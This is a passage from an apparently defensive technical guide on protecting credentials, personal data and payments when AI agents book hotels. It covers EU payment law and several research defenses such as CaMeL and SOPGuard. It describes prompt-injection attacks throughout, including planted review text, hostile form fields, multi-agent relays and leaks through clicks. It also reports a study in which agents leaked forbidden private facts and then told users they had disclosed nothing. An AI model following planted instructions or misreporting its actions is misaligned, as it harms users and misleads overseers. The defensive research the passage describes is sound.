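N is the number of passkeys, ε₁ is the chance of forging a signature, ε₂ is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, q is the number of requests, and λ is the length of r in bits. With a 128-bit r and a billion requests, the last term is about 3 in 10²¹. The proof assumes that the custodian's software follows the protocol, that the user's device shows the operation correctly, and that the description includes every detail that matters. If the description left out the cancellation terms, the agent could use a valid signature to book a non-refundable room.

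Signing every operation would be tedious, so the user can also sign a standing grant, such as permission to read the inbox until a certain time. The agent still holds no credential that the email service would accept. But an attacker who steers the agent can use the grant as often as it allows, so a broad grant protects against misuse little better than a proxy with fixed rules. SUDP also can't protect a user who approves a harmful operation.

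### Why the seventh property needs special hardware

According to Yu and colleagues, SUDP without special hardware has all seven properties except protection against an attacker who reads the custodian's memory. The hotel requires the API key in the request, so the custodian has to decrypt the key before sending it, and any hostile code running inside the custodian at that moment can read the key. Erasing the key right after sending it shortens the exposure but can't eliminate it.

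A trusted execution environment can close this gap. It is a protected area of a processor that hides a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. If the custodian runs inside it, the protection depends on how secure the hardware is.

Without that hardware, a hijacked custodian could wait for the user to approve a €240 room and then copy every secret in the store. This is possible because the custodian encrypts all the user's secrets under a single key and unlocks that key for every operation. The signature describes one booking, but only the custodian's own software enforces that limit.

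The key that decrypts the stored data comes from the user's passkey during an approval, so a thief who copies the store gets only encrypted data. A user who loses every enrolled passkey also loses access to the store.

The claim of six properties slightly overstates what SUDP does for rotation. SUDP regularly replaces its own encryption keys, but that doesn't change the hotel's API key in the store. A stolen API key stops working only if the hotel issues a new one and revokes the old one, and many services leave this to the customer.

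### How SUDP rates against other systems

The table shows some of the ratings that Yu and colleagues gave SUDP and ten alternatives on the seven properties. Vault is HashiCorp's secret store, the Claude proxy is the pattern in Anthropic's deployment guide, IronClaw is an open-source agent runtime, and Agentic JWT is a proposed token format.

| Property | Vault | Claude proxy | IronClaw | Agentic JWT | SUDP |
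|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval traces to the user | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Approval covers one operation | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Use stays within the user's limits | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Secret survives a hijacked agent | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Secret survives theft of stored data | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Secret survives reading of memory | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
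| Theft in one period is no help in another | No | No | No | No | Yes |

SUDP's lead is less impressive than it looks because its designers chose the properties and rated their own protocol. They rated the other systems from public documentation and stress that a "No" reflects a system's goals, not its quality. The Claude proxy gets a "No" for staying within the user's limits even though it can restrict the agent to listed addresses, presumably because the developer sets those limits and the user doesn't sign them.

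The overall pattern is still convincing. Brokers tend to hide the secret without asking the user about each operation, while delegation tokens record the user's permission but leave the token with the agent. SUDP both hides the secret and records the user's permission. In a test of its reference software, a call took 1.21 milliseconds, while a direct call took 0.45. The test used a simulated passkey and no human approver, so it left out the main burden, the user's time, which Yu and colleagues have not yet measured.

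### Keys that never leave the hardware

A security chip can use a private key without releasing it, because the service needs only a signature, whereas an API key must be sent to the service in full. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator uses this difference to give agents something like passkeys.

The authenticator is a background program, separate from the agent, whose keys stay in hardware such as the Secure Enclave in Apple's devices. It creates a different key pair for each combination of agent and service. Signing in works as it does with a passkey, including the protection against look-alike sites, but without requiring a gesture from the user each time. The software that launched the agent takes the place of the browser and reads the service's address from the live connection, without any input from the model. The authenticator signs only after checking that the user has approved this service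 and action. The service then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

The service can also require a minimum level of protection for an agent's keys. Ganesan defines four levels, from keys stored in ordinary software to keys in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code. For example, a package registry could accept a new release only if the agent's keys are in dedicated hardware and a person has approved the release.

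Ganesan expects that the Agent Authenticator would have blocked both the Nx and the Shai-Hulud thefts. The Nx malware would have found no credentials on the disk. Shai-Hulud would have needed a person's approval to publish each package, and any credentials it took would not have worked on another machine. These predictions are untested. The Agent Authenticator has no full implementation yet, and its security analysis is informal.

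Hardware prevents malware from copying a key but not from sending the authenticator requests to use it. The authenticator refuses requests from programs it didn't launch, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. For dangerous actions, the design therefore also has the user approve the request on a phone or other device.

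Services also have to accept the agent's signatures, directly or through an existing system such as OAuth. If the hotel accepts only an API key, the Agent Authenticator falls back on an ordinary broker, and the key again has to pass through software that an attacker might control. A proxy is the practical choice for such a hotel today, and it should check the action and price as well as the host.

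## Filling forms with personal data the site must receive

Unlike a password or an API key, a passport number is itself information the hotel needs, so the designer has to control which recipient gets which value.

Suppose the hotel's form asks for the guest's name, email address, mobile number, home address, date of birth, passport number, purpose of travel, arrival time and special requests. The user has diabetes and needs to keep insulin cold. The form also has card fields, which belong with payment.

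### Leaving fields out

Data minimization means collecting and sharing only the data needed for a purpose. EU data protection law requires this of organizations that handle personal data, and an agent can do it for the user by leaving optional fields blank. Here the mobile number, home address and purpose of travel are optional. Some hotels ask for the passport only at check-in, in which case the agent doesn't need its number.

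A page can make optional fields look useful. *GapLeak* (2026) tests agents on paired versions of websites for tasks such as travel booking and medical intake. Both versions require the same fields, but the manipulated one spreads the form over several steps and suggests that extra detail would help with the task. It contains no instruction to open private files, so a filter for planted commands may find nothing. A better defense is software outside the model that submits only the fields on a fixed list for that kind of task, and asks the user if the site requires another.

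AgentDAM, a 2025 benchmark by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, measures how well agents practice data minimization during web tasks. It showed that models can appear more careful when asked whether a disclosure is appropriate than they are when they act.

*SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) measured what user information agents reveal when no site is trying to trick them. It used 180 shopping tasks for Amazon and eBay, each with notes about an invented user that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts. For example, an agent buying glucose test strips needed to know about the user's diabetes but not the user's divorce. Two agent programs ran every task with three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs.

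Agents disclosed irrelevant facts in every configuration, often through clicks. An agent that clicks on a "divorce party" product reveals much the same to the shop as one that types "divorced" into the search box. With GPT-4o and the Browser Use program on Amazon, the researchers counted 905 disclosures through actions and 182 through text, the source of their headline five-to-one ratio. On eBay, however, the same agent disclosed more through text (58) than through actions (28). The Amazon counts also exclude disclosures that only implied a fact. Including those brings the totals to 950 through actions and 507 through text, or about two to one. A filter on typed text would still miss about two-thirds of these Amazon disclosures.

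In a small test with 13 invented users, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the rate from 59 to 86 disclosures per 100 actions. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked much better. It also raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points and noticeably lowered it in only one of twelve comparisons. The three models tested are old by now, but removing facts beforehand keeps any model from disclosing them.

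### Placeholders for the fields that remain

For the values that the hotel does need, a broker can work much as it does for passwords:

1. The broker gives the model a list of names, such as "passport_number" and "email", without the values.
2. The model reads the form and asks the broker to put passport_number in the field labeled "Passport no."
3. The broker checks the page's origin, the field, and the address to which the form will send its contents.
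4. If a release rule allows all three, the agent stops reading the page while the broker fills in the value and submits the form.
5. The broker blanks out the number on later pages, such as the booking confirmation, before the agent reads them.

The release rules might look like this:

| Value | Permitted origin | Permitted field | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| email | https://www.hotel.example | Contact email | Once per booking |
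| passport_number | https://www.hotel.example | Guest's identity document | Once per booking |
| diagnosis | None | None | Never |

The broker has to check the field as well as the site, because the hotel's review form has the same origin as its booking form, and an attacker could plant text that gets the agent to enter the passport number in the review form. Websites can mark name, address and birthday fields with standard autofill codes, but passport numbers have no standard code. Someone therefore has to identify the passport field for each hotel, or the user has to confirm it.

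Checking the origin is also harder for personal data than for a password. A passport number may legitimately go to any hotel or airline, so on a new site the broker has no saved address to check against and has to ask the user.

Some pages also contain a form from another company. INTACT, the system in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), holds any input to such a form until the user consents. It also hides the data from the model when the model decides what to type. In one test, a hostile field contained a German sentence from the page and an instruction to enter the words that followed it. The model couldn't see those words but guessed the first one correctly. A model won't guess a passport number this way, but it could often guess a nationality from the language of the user's request.

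Substitution can also protect personal data on pages the agent reads. *CAPED* (2026) describes an earlier design in which software on the user's device replaces names, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders of the same type. A proxy restores the real values when the agent acts. In *PrivWeb*, a similar system by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a model on the user's machine hides private details, and the agent pauses for highly sensitive ones until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". Any detail that either system fails to recognize still reaches the agent.

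### When the model has to know the value

A placeholder is enough when the model only has to move a value from one place to another, but not when the task depends on what the value is. For example, if the user asks for a hotel that suits their medical condition, a model given only the placeholder "medical_condition" can't determine whether to look for a fridge or a step-free entrance.

In experiments, agents that operate phones performed worse when such information was hidden. According to *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), agents did better when they could see the private details the task needed, but not as well as when they could see everything. This seems to conflict with the improvement Roh and colleagues measured. The results probably differ because Roh and colleagues removed facts from the user's request, while masking hides parts of the screen that the agent uses to navigate.

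*GUIGuard-Bench* also considers replacing real values with plausible fake ones. A fake passport number in the right format would help an agent recognize the field. But if the agent has to choose a hotel that suits the user's medical needs, a fake diagnosis would lead it to choose the wrong one.

It is better to turn the diagnosis into a practical requirement before the agent starts. The user, or a small model on the user's device, could replace "diabetes" with "fridge in the room". The agent can search for that, and the hotel learns only that a guest wants a fridge. Unusual requirements reveal more, since a hotel could easily guess the illness of a guest who asks to be within walking distance of a dialysis clinic.

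If the agent does know the diagnosis, its choices can reveal it. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learned a private fact on one website and then did a task on another. The user had told every agent not to reveal personal details to any website. The second site offered options that matched possible facts, along with a general option that completed the task equally well. In one case, an agent read that the user belonged to a trade union, then registered the user for a community event. It could register through the union or choose "Continue without an organization".

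Across 7,630 sessions with six models, agents chose the option that matched the private fact 61.1% of the time and the general option 31.2% of the time. When they had not learned the fact, they chose the general option 87.2% of the time. The websites were simple and synthetic, and an agent may have picked the matching option because it seemed more helpful. But the user had forbidden the disclosure, and the general option would have been enough to complete the task.

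In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the information, but it still revealed it in 56.7% of them. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user afterward that it had disclosed nothing personal. One model opened the guide for the user's subscription plan and said it had used the plan's name only "internally". A designer therefore can't use the agent's report as evidence that the data stayed private.

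Picking one of n options conveys at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among eight hotels conveys at most 3 bits. But the bits add up over many choices, and thirty yes-or-no choices can convey any nine-digit passport number, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. An agent that can see the number and follows an attacker's instructions could leak it through its choices without typing any of the digits.

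Agents in *AgentTell* leaked much less when the earlier task didn't require the private fact, mainly because they rarely wrote it in their notes. For the hotel booking, this suggests starting a new session that contains the dates, the budget and the need for a fridge, and nothing from the user's medical records.

### Tracking where data came from

Some tasks need private data and untrusted web pages in the same session. Information-flow control labels each piece of data and checks the labels before the data leaves. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, the labels usually record confidentiality (whether the data is public or secret) and integrity (whether its source is trusted). Anything computed from labeled data inherits the labels:

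labels(output) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ …

A summary of an email that contains a passport number is therefore as secret as the email. This rule is hard to apply to a language model, because its output may depend on anything in its context. If the context contains a passport number, a bank statement and a hotel review, then to be safe, software must put the labels of all three on everything the model writes next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and points out that it defeats the purpose of labels.

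CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, reduces the problem by splitting the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his own earlier proposal. Applied to the hotel booking, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that searches for rooms, picks one and books it.
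2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs to make sense of text from a website, it calls a second model that can read the text but can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. The chosen room came from the hotel's site, for example, and the passport number from the user's profile.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as "the passport number may go only to the hotel". The system can ask the user about cases that the policy doesn't allow automatically.

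The planning model never reads the reviews, so a hostile review can't add a step that emails the passport number to an attacker, though it can still cause the second model to pick a worse room. Only a policy can catch that, such as one that checks the price and cancellation terms, and someone has to write and maintain those policies.

CaMeL also makes agents finish fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on multi-step professional tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These figures don't include any further drop from policies like the one for the passport number, because the researchers ran CaMeL without policies.

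Other tests found a larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59. SecureClaw's designers had to adapt CaMeL for the comparison, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but its usefulness fell sharply. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss from information-flow control grows with the number of tool calls a task needs.

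The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent summarized the data and included the summary in its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. After the researchers changed the system to send instructions and data separately, no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

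Applying CaMeL to a browser is harder because the planning model can't look at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The system kept up to 57% of an ordinary agent's performance when allowed five attempts at each task, but only 28% on the first attempt. An attacker could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice to get the agent to click on it. Policies are also hard to apply, because an instruction to click at certain coordinates doesn't show whether the click will submit a passport number.

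A less restrictive design lets the model read what it needs and checks only what leaves. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which labels sensitive records by their source and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. A separate model call, which never sees the conversation, compares the protected records with the proposed output. This caught some indirect leaks, such as when an attacker mixes real and invented records in a document, asks the agent to tidy it, and learns which records are real from the ones the agent refuses to delete. FlowSeal kept leaks between 0% and 3.3% and completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. It is not designed to stop prompt injection, so it would need another defense for that.

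### A same-origin policy for agents

Under the browser's same-origin policy, a script on one site can't read data from a page with a different origin. An agent can get around this without exploiting a browser bug, by reading the user's airline account and then typing what it read into a form on another site.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry private data from one site to another. An agent first handled private data on a site such as a bank or an airline, then visited a second site with planted instructions to reveal it. With GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, airline data ended up on a Reddit page in 11% of runs and in an attacker's Google form in every run. Without planted instructions, no data crossed between sites visited separately. But when one site's page contained a frame from the other and the user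 asked for a summary of the whole page, the agent copied private data between them every time.

The SOPGuard defense labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. When the agent produces new text, the model identifies which earlier data went into it, and the text inherits that data's labels. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If they differ, it shows both origins in a pop-up and waits for the user to approve or deny.

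SOPGuard cut the violation rate to zero in the main tests. It caused no statistically significant drop in completed tasks on four benchmarks, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer. The zero rate depends on the user, because SOPGuard lets the data through if the user approves. It also depends on the model tracing its own sources correctly. GPT-5.4 traced them accurately, but a smaller model was less accurate. Attacks aimed at the tracing step succeeded slightly more often.

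SOPGuard suits the hotel form less well than these results suggest. If the agent copies the passport number from the user's airline profile, SOPGuard warns the user about a transfer they wanted. If the user pastes the number into the conversation, it has no web origin and therefore no label, so SOPGuard's rules would let the agent type it into any site. A designer would have to add a label for the user's own data. SOPGuard also checks only what the agent writes, so it would miss the revealing clicks in *AgentTell*.

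### Proving a fact without sending the document

A form may ask for a date of birth only to confirm that the guest is an adult. Selective disclosure lets the user prove this without revealing the date. The user needs a digital identity wallet, an app that holds signed credentials from an issuer such as a government. In SD-JWT, one of the main formats, the issuer calculates a hash for each fact:

h = SHA-256(salt ‖ name ‖ value)

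The salt is a random string, different for each fact. The issuer signs the list of hashes and gives it to the wallet with the facts and the salts. To prove that the user is over 18, the wallet sends the signed list with the salt, name and value for "over 18: yes". The hotel recalculates that hash, finds it in the list and checks the issuer's signature. It can't work out the date of birth by trying every possible date, because it doesn't have the salt for that fact. The wallet can also sign a random number from the hotel, so that someone who copies the proof can't reuse it.

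The wallet acts as a broker. The agent passes on the hotel's request, the user approves it on a phone, and the wallet can encrypt the reply so that only the hotel can read it. If the wallet sends the same signed list every time, two hotels could still compare lists and recognize the same guest, so wallets need a supply of separately signed copies.

EU member states must offer their citizens a wallet by the end of December 2026, but it helps with this booking only if the hotel accepts it. If the hotel has to record the passport number, the wallet must send the real one, though it can leave out the photograph and place of birth.

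### The hotel form, field by field

With these methods, the form could be filled in as follows:

| Field | What the hotel receives | What supplies it | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The name in the passport | Broker | A placeholder |
| Email | The user's address, or an alias that forwards to it | Broker | A placeholder |
| Mobile number | Nothing | – | Nothing |
| Home address | Nothing | – | Nothing |
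| Date of birth | "Over 18", or the date if the hotel doesn't accept wallets | Wallet or broker | A placeholder |
| Passport number | The real number | Broker | A placeholder |
| Purpose of travel | Nothing | – | Nothing |
| Arrival time | "After 6 p.m." | Model | The time |
| Special requests | "Fridge in the room, please" | Model | The requirement, without the diagnosis |

The special requests field is the hardest to control because it accepts any text. A broker can search for the passport number, but it can't list every way of describing diabetes. The most reliable protection is to keep the diagnosis out of the session. If the user has to mention it, for example to ask for medical help during the stay, they can write that sentence themselves and have the broker insert it.

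The hotel might also have another company collect passport details through a frame in the booking page. The address bar would still show the hotel's site, but the passport number would go to the other company. The broker should compare the frame's origin with its release rule and, since they differ, show the user the company's address before sending anything. A user who doesn't recognize the company could leave the field blank and show the passport at the front desk, if the hotel allows it.

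## What strong-authentication law requires when an agent pays

In Europe, the law specifies how the user's bank must check that the user approved the €240 payment, so a developer needs to know the rules before choosing a payment design. The main rule, strong customer authentication (SCA), requires a payer to prove their identity with at least two independent elements. It comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, with details in technical standards that took effect in 2019. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. Banks must apply SCA when a customer accesses a payment account online, makes an electronic payment, or does something else remotely that carries a risk of fraud.

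### Two elements and one amount

| Category | What it means | Example | Could an agent supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Something only the user knows | Password or PIN | Yes, if the user reveals it |
| Possession | Something only the user has | Phone | Only if it can read the codes the phone receives |
| Inherence | Something the user is | Fingerprint or face | No |

Strong customer authentication (SCA) requires two elements from different categories, and stealing one must not compromise the other. In a 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical standards for SCA, concluded that the number and security code printed on a card count as neither knowledge nor possession. An agent that has only the user's card details therefore can't supply either element.

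For a remote payment, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking. In the hotel booking, it could work like this:

1. The agent fills in the hotel's checkout page, and the hotel's payment company sends the amount and the hotel's name to the user's bank.
2. The bank's app on the user's phone shows "€240 to Hotel Example".
3. The user approves with a fingerprint, which unlocks a key on the phone.
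4. The phone uses the key to calculate a code from the amount and the payee.
5. The bank checks the code and lets the payment through.

The standards leave the calculation to the bank. One possibility is:

code = HMAC(K, amount ‖ payee ‖ r)

K is a key that the phone shares with the bank, and r is a number used only once. If the hotel then asks for €260, the bank's own calculation gives a different result, so the code is invalid.

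PSD2 also requires customers to take all reasonable steps to keep passwords, PINs and similar credentials safe, which matters for anyone thinking of giving them to an agent.

### The regulation that will replace these rules

The EU is about to move most of PSD2's payment rules into a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026).

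The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months after that. Even if the EU publishes it before the end of December, banks won't have to follow most of it until about October 2028. A product launched before then has to comply with PSD2.

The negotiated text, which the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026, is settled unless Parliament amends it. It keeps dynamic linking and expressly requires SCA for creating a payment token remotely and for raising a spending limit, both of which an agent product might want to do. It also lets a bank use two inherence elements, such as a face and a fingerprint, if the bank can show they are independent. Its authentication articles contain no separate rule for AI agents. The EBA has a year after entry into force to draft new technical standards, so the amounts in today's exemptions could change.

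### When the user approves each payment

The simplest way to comply is for the agent to prepare the payment and the user to approve it on their phone. The agent never has the password or the code, and neither the bank nor the hotel has to change anything. But the user has to be available, so an agent that finds the last €240 room at three in the morning may lose it while the user sleeps.

Hotels complicate this because the final price may be unknown at booking. The bank can then block an amount the user has agreed to, and the authentication code covers that amount. The Council's text allows the block only if the user has consented to the precise amount, and it requires the bank to release any excess once it learns the final price. It names hotel reservations as a case where consumers need this protection.

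Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee. Once the user approves those, the bank has met its legal duty, and the rule does not require it to show the city, the dates or the cancellation terms. If the agent picks the €290 non-refundable room in the wrong city, the phone shows "€290 to Hotel Example", which looks right. The payee shown may also be a booking site or the hotel's parent company. The agent's software has to show the user the city, dates and cancellation terms separately.

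### Payments that don't need authentication

The technical standards let banks skip SCA for some payments:

| Exemption | Main condition | Does the €240 room qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | At most €30, until earlier exempt payments pass €100 or number five | No |
| Trusted payee | The user has put the hotel on a list at the bank, using SCA | Only if the hotel is already on the list |
| Recurring payment | The same amount to the same payee, with SCA the first time | No |
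| Low fraud risk | At most €500, depending on the payment provider's fraud rate | Possibly |

The low-value exemption would cover a museum ticket, but an agent can't use it to pay €240 in eight installments of €30, because the running limit would stop the series.

The trusted-payee exemption has no limit on the amount. It would suit someone who often stays with the same hotel chain, but if an attacker later hijacks the agent with planted text, the agent can book several expensive rooms there without further authentication. It can't use the exemption to send money to a stranger's account unless the user has listed the stranger, and it can't extend the list on its own because adding a payee requires SCA.

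Under the low-fraud exemption, a provider can exempt card payments of up to €100 if fraud makes up no more than 0.13% of the value of its remote card payments, up to €250 at 0.06%, and up to €500 at 0.01%. The provider can therefore exempt the €240 room only if its fraud rate is 0.06% or lower. It also has to check each payment for warning signs such as an unusual device or location, and an agent that pays from a browser in a distant data center may set these off. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) adds that many fraud systems raise an alert when payment requests arrive in quick succession, which can happen when an agent is making legitimate payments.

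The bank can always insist on authentication, even when an exemption applies, so an agent that relies on exemptions still needs a way to reach the user.

When the bank doesn't require SCA, PSD2 protects the user from any loss on an unauthorized payment, unless the user acted fraudulently. This gives banks a reason to be careful with exemptions. The protection doesn't cover a payment the user authorized and later regretted.

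An agent could also phone the hotel and read out the card number, since SCA doesn't apply to telephone orders. This exposes the full number to the model, whoever answers, and any recording of the call.

### When the hotel takes the money later

Hotels often charge a card when the user isn't there, for example at checkout or after a no-show. In a merchant-initiated payment, the user authenticates once, when agreeing to let the hotel charge the card, and the hotel later submits the charge without the user's involvement. This looks useful for agents because one approval could cover a payment made days later.

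The Council's text exempts merchant-initiated payments from strong authentication only if the payee initiates them "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". An agent that chooses a room and presses "Pay now" is acting for the payer, so calling the payment merchant-initiated would be hard to defend. This is an inference from the wording, which doesn't address AI agents.

The exemption fits better if a travel company does the searching. The user could authenticate when authorizing the company to charge up to €300 for a suitable room in Lisbon once one becomes available. The company's software would then find the room and charge the card without the user taking part. If the user's own AI assistant ran the same search and told the company when to charge, the payment would be much harder to classify, although the user would see little difference.

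Under PSD2, a user has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund if they didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge is more than they could reasonably have expected. A €900 charge under a €300 agreement might qualify, but a €290 charge for the wrong room probably wouldn't, because the amount is within what the user expected.

The new regulation adds a similar arrangement for recurring bank transfers. The user and the payee agree on how often payments happen and how much they may vary, and the user approves the arrangement with SCA. The bank then sends each transfer when the payee requests it. This provision applies as soon as the regulation enters into force. The arrangement would suit an agent that manages rent or utility bills, but not one that books a single hotel room.

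### When another company authenticates the user

A bank can have another company, such as the maker of a phone wallet, carry out SCA on its behalf. This is called delegated authentication. The user still has to supply two elements, but to the other company's software. The Council's text requires the bank to have an outsourcing agreement with any technical provider that provides and verifies the elements. An AI company therefore can't decide that its own sign-in is good enough for the user's bank.

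With such an agreement in place, the AI company's app could show "€240 to Hotel Example", ask for a fingerprint and send proof of the approval to the bank. The part of the app that collects the fingerprint has to be outside the agent's control, because if the agent could trigger the approval itself, the proof would not show that the user had approved the payment.

The law firm Freshfields goes further and suggests that, after the user completes SCA, the agent could receive a token, limited in time and scope, attesting that the user authenticated. Alternatively, the agent could present proof of authentication through a restricted interface without holding the credentials. Freshfields says that firms may need to ask regulators for guidance because no current rules explicitly address authentication initiated by a non-human.

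The main obstacle to such a token is dynamic linking, which requires authentication to be tied to a specific amount and a specific payee. Suppose that on Monday the user approves "a hotel in Lisbon, up to €300", and on Wednesday the agent finds a room for €240. On Monday the user approved only a maximum price and a type of business. A signed record of that approval might help settle a dispute about what the user wanted, but it does not meet the requirement by itself. If the user instead authenticates on Wednesday, the token meets the requirement, but the user again has to approve each payment.

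### Why the agent should not have both the password and the code

A developer could avoid these restrictions by giving the agent the user's banking password and access to the text messages containing one-time codes. The bank would receive two correct elements and would probably accept the payment.

Letting an agent read both the user's password and the codes texted to their phone defeats the purpose of strong customer authentication (SCA), because the two elements are no longer independent. Normally, a thief who tricks someone out of a password still needs the phone, but here one planted instruction can expose both the password and the code. The code also stops being evidence that the user has the phone in hand, since anyone or anything able to read the messages could have supplied it.

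Dynamic linking doesn't make the design safe. A code for paying €240 to the hotel can't authorize €2,400 to an attacker, but a hijacked agent can start a second payment and read the new code when it arrives. The message may state the attacker's name and the amount, which the user would notice if they read it, but the agent reads it first. Approval by fingerprint in the bank's app is safer because there is no code for the agent to read or copy.

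The user may also have breached the duty to keep credentials safe. The consequences depend on whether a court would consider this gross negligence, which the Council's text describes as a significant degree of carelessness. Its example is keeping the credentials beside the card in a form that others can easily find. Putting a password and card number in the same prompt looks quite similar. Under the same text, courts should also consider how new and complex the fraud was, which would help a victim of prompt injection, and whether the bank gave clear warnings. A bank that had told customers never to give codes to AI agents would have a stronger case.

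Under PSD2, the bank has to refund an unauthorized payment before arguing about negligence. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) summarizes a ruling of 15 October about a Polish customer who followed a fake link and entered her banking login on a copy of her bank's website. The thief took about €700, and the bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. The court held that the bank must refund such a payment by the end of the next business day, unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The bank can then try to recover the money, but it has to prove gross negligence.

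The same rule should help a user whose agent typed the login into the fake page, if the payment counts as unauthorized. The new regulation will weaken that rule: under the Council's text, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence can withhold the refund and take up to 15 business days to investigate. The bank still bears the burden of proof, and a record of completed SCA is not necessarily enough to prove that the user authorized the payment.

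The law is less clear when the agent itself overspends. The Council's text treats a payment as unauthorized if a third party started or changed it without the user's consent. If the user set a limit of €300 and the agent, holding the user's credentials, paid €900, a court would have to decide whether the agent counts as a third party or as the user's own tool.

### What open banking did about shared passwords

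Banks have already faced this problem with budgeting apps, which used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, sign in as the customer and copy the transactions from the page. The bank couldn't tell the app from the customer, the app could see and do whatever the customer could, and the only sure way to stop it was to change the password.

PSD2 replaced this with open banking. Companies that read account data or start payments need authorization from a regulator and must identify themselves to the bank. Banks must give them access when the customer consents. In the UK, a separate order required the nine largest banks and building societies to build interfaces to a common standard and to pay for the body that maintains it.

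The new EU regulation makes dedicated programming interfaces the default route for access and lists twelve obstacles that banks may not create, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. Customers also get a dashboard where they can withdraw a company's access without changing their password.

The Council's text requires payment initiation companies, which start transfers from a customer's bank account, to keep the customer's credentials from everyone except the customer and the bank. They must not store sensitive payment data or change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment. A designer would give a broker much the same duties. SCA with dynamic linking still applies, so the user approves the €240 transfer with the bank.

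An AI company that starts bank transfers for its users would probably need this authorization or a partner that has it, because the regulation bans unauthorized firms from providing payment services. This requirement less clearly applies to a browser agent that clicks through the user's ordinary online bank.

Open banking shows that shared passwords can be replaced, but it took a legal duty on banks to do it. Hotels and shops have no such duty, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows that some will resist. Open banking also leaves a gap that matters for agents, because the Council's text forbids banks from checking the consent a customer gave to a payment initiation company. If the company relays an instruction from a hijacked agent, the main safeguard left is the user's own check of the amount and payee on the bank's screen.

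### What the UK is considering

The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, which opened on 14 July 2026, acknowledges that the UK's rules predate modern AI and may not fully accommodate agents that make payments. Question 15 asks how the rules need to adapt, and whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. The government has not yet proposed answers.

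It has, however, committed to begin revoking the UK's SCA regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms, can replace them with rules based more on outcomes. An earlier review had found that SCA reduced fraud but made paying too cumbersome. If the new rules set a level of safety and left the method to the bank, they could allow approvals such as "a Lisbon hotel, up to €300". Until the rules are replaced, the present requirements apply to agents too. The FCA is also letting firms test new products in its Supercharged Sandbox.

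The government also plans a new right for variable recurring payments, in which the user approves an arrangement once and a payment company then takes varying amounts from the user's bank account. One option is to require banks to let an authorized company register a payment mandate for a whole series of payments. This would suit an agent that pays many small bills much better than a stored card number, because the bank would know about the arrangement.

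Freshfields tries to predict who would pay when an agent goes wrong by looking at the UK's rules on customers tricked into sending money to a fraudster. In most of those cases, the customer's bank has to reimburse them up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. If regulators treated agents the same way, banks could face large losses, so Freshfields advises them to consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract. The comparison is weakest for ordinary mistakes, such as an agent misreading a €300 limit, because the user loses money without any fraud and the reimbursement rules were not written for that.

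### Who bears the loss in the United States

US federal law has no general equivalent of SCA for consumer payments. It mainly determines who bears the loss from an unauthorized payment. Regulation E covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

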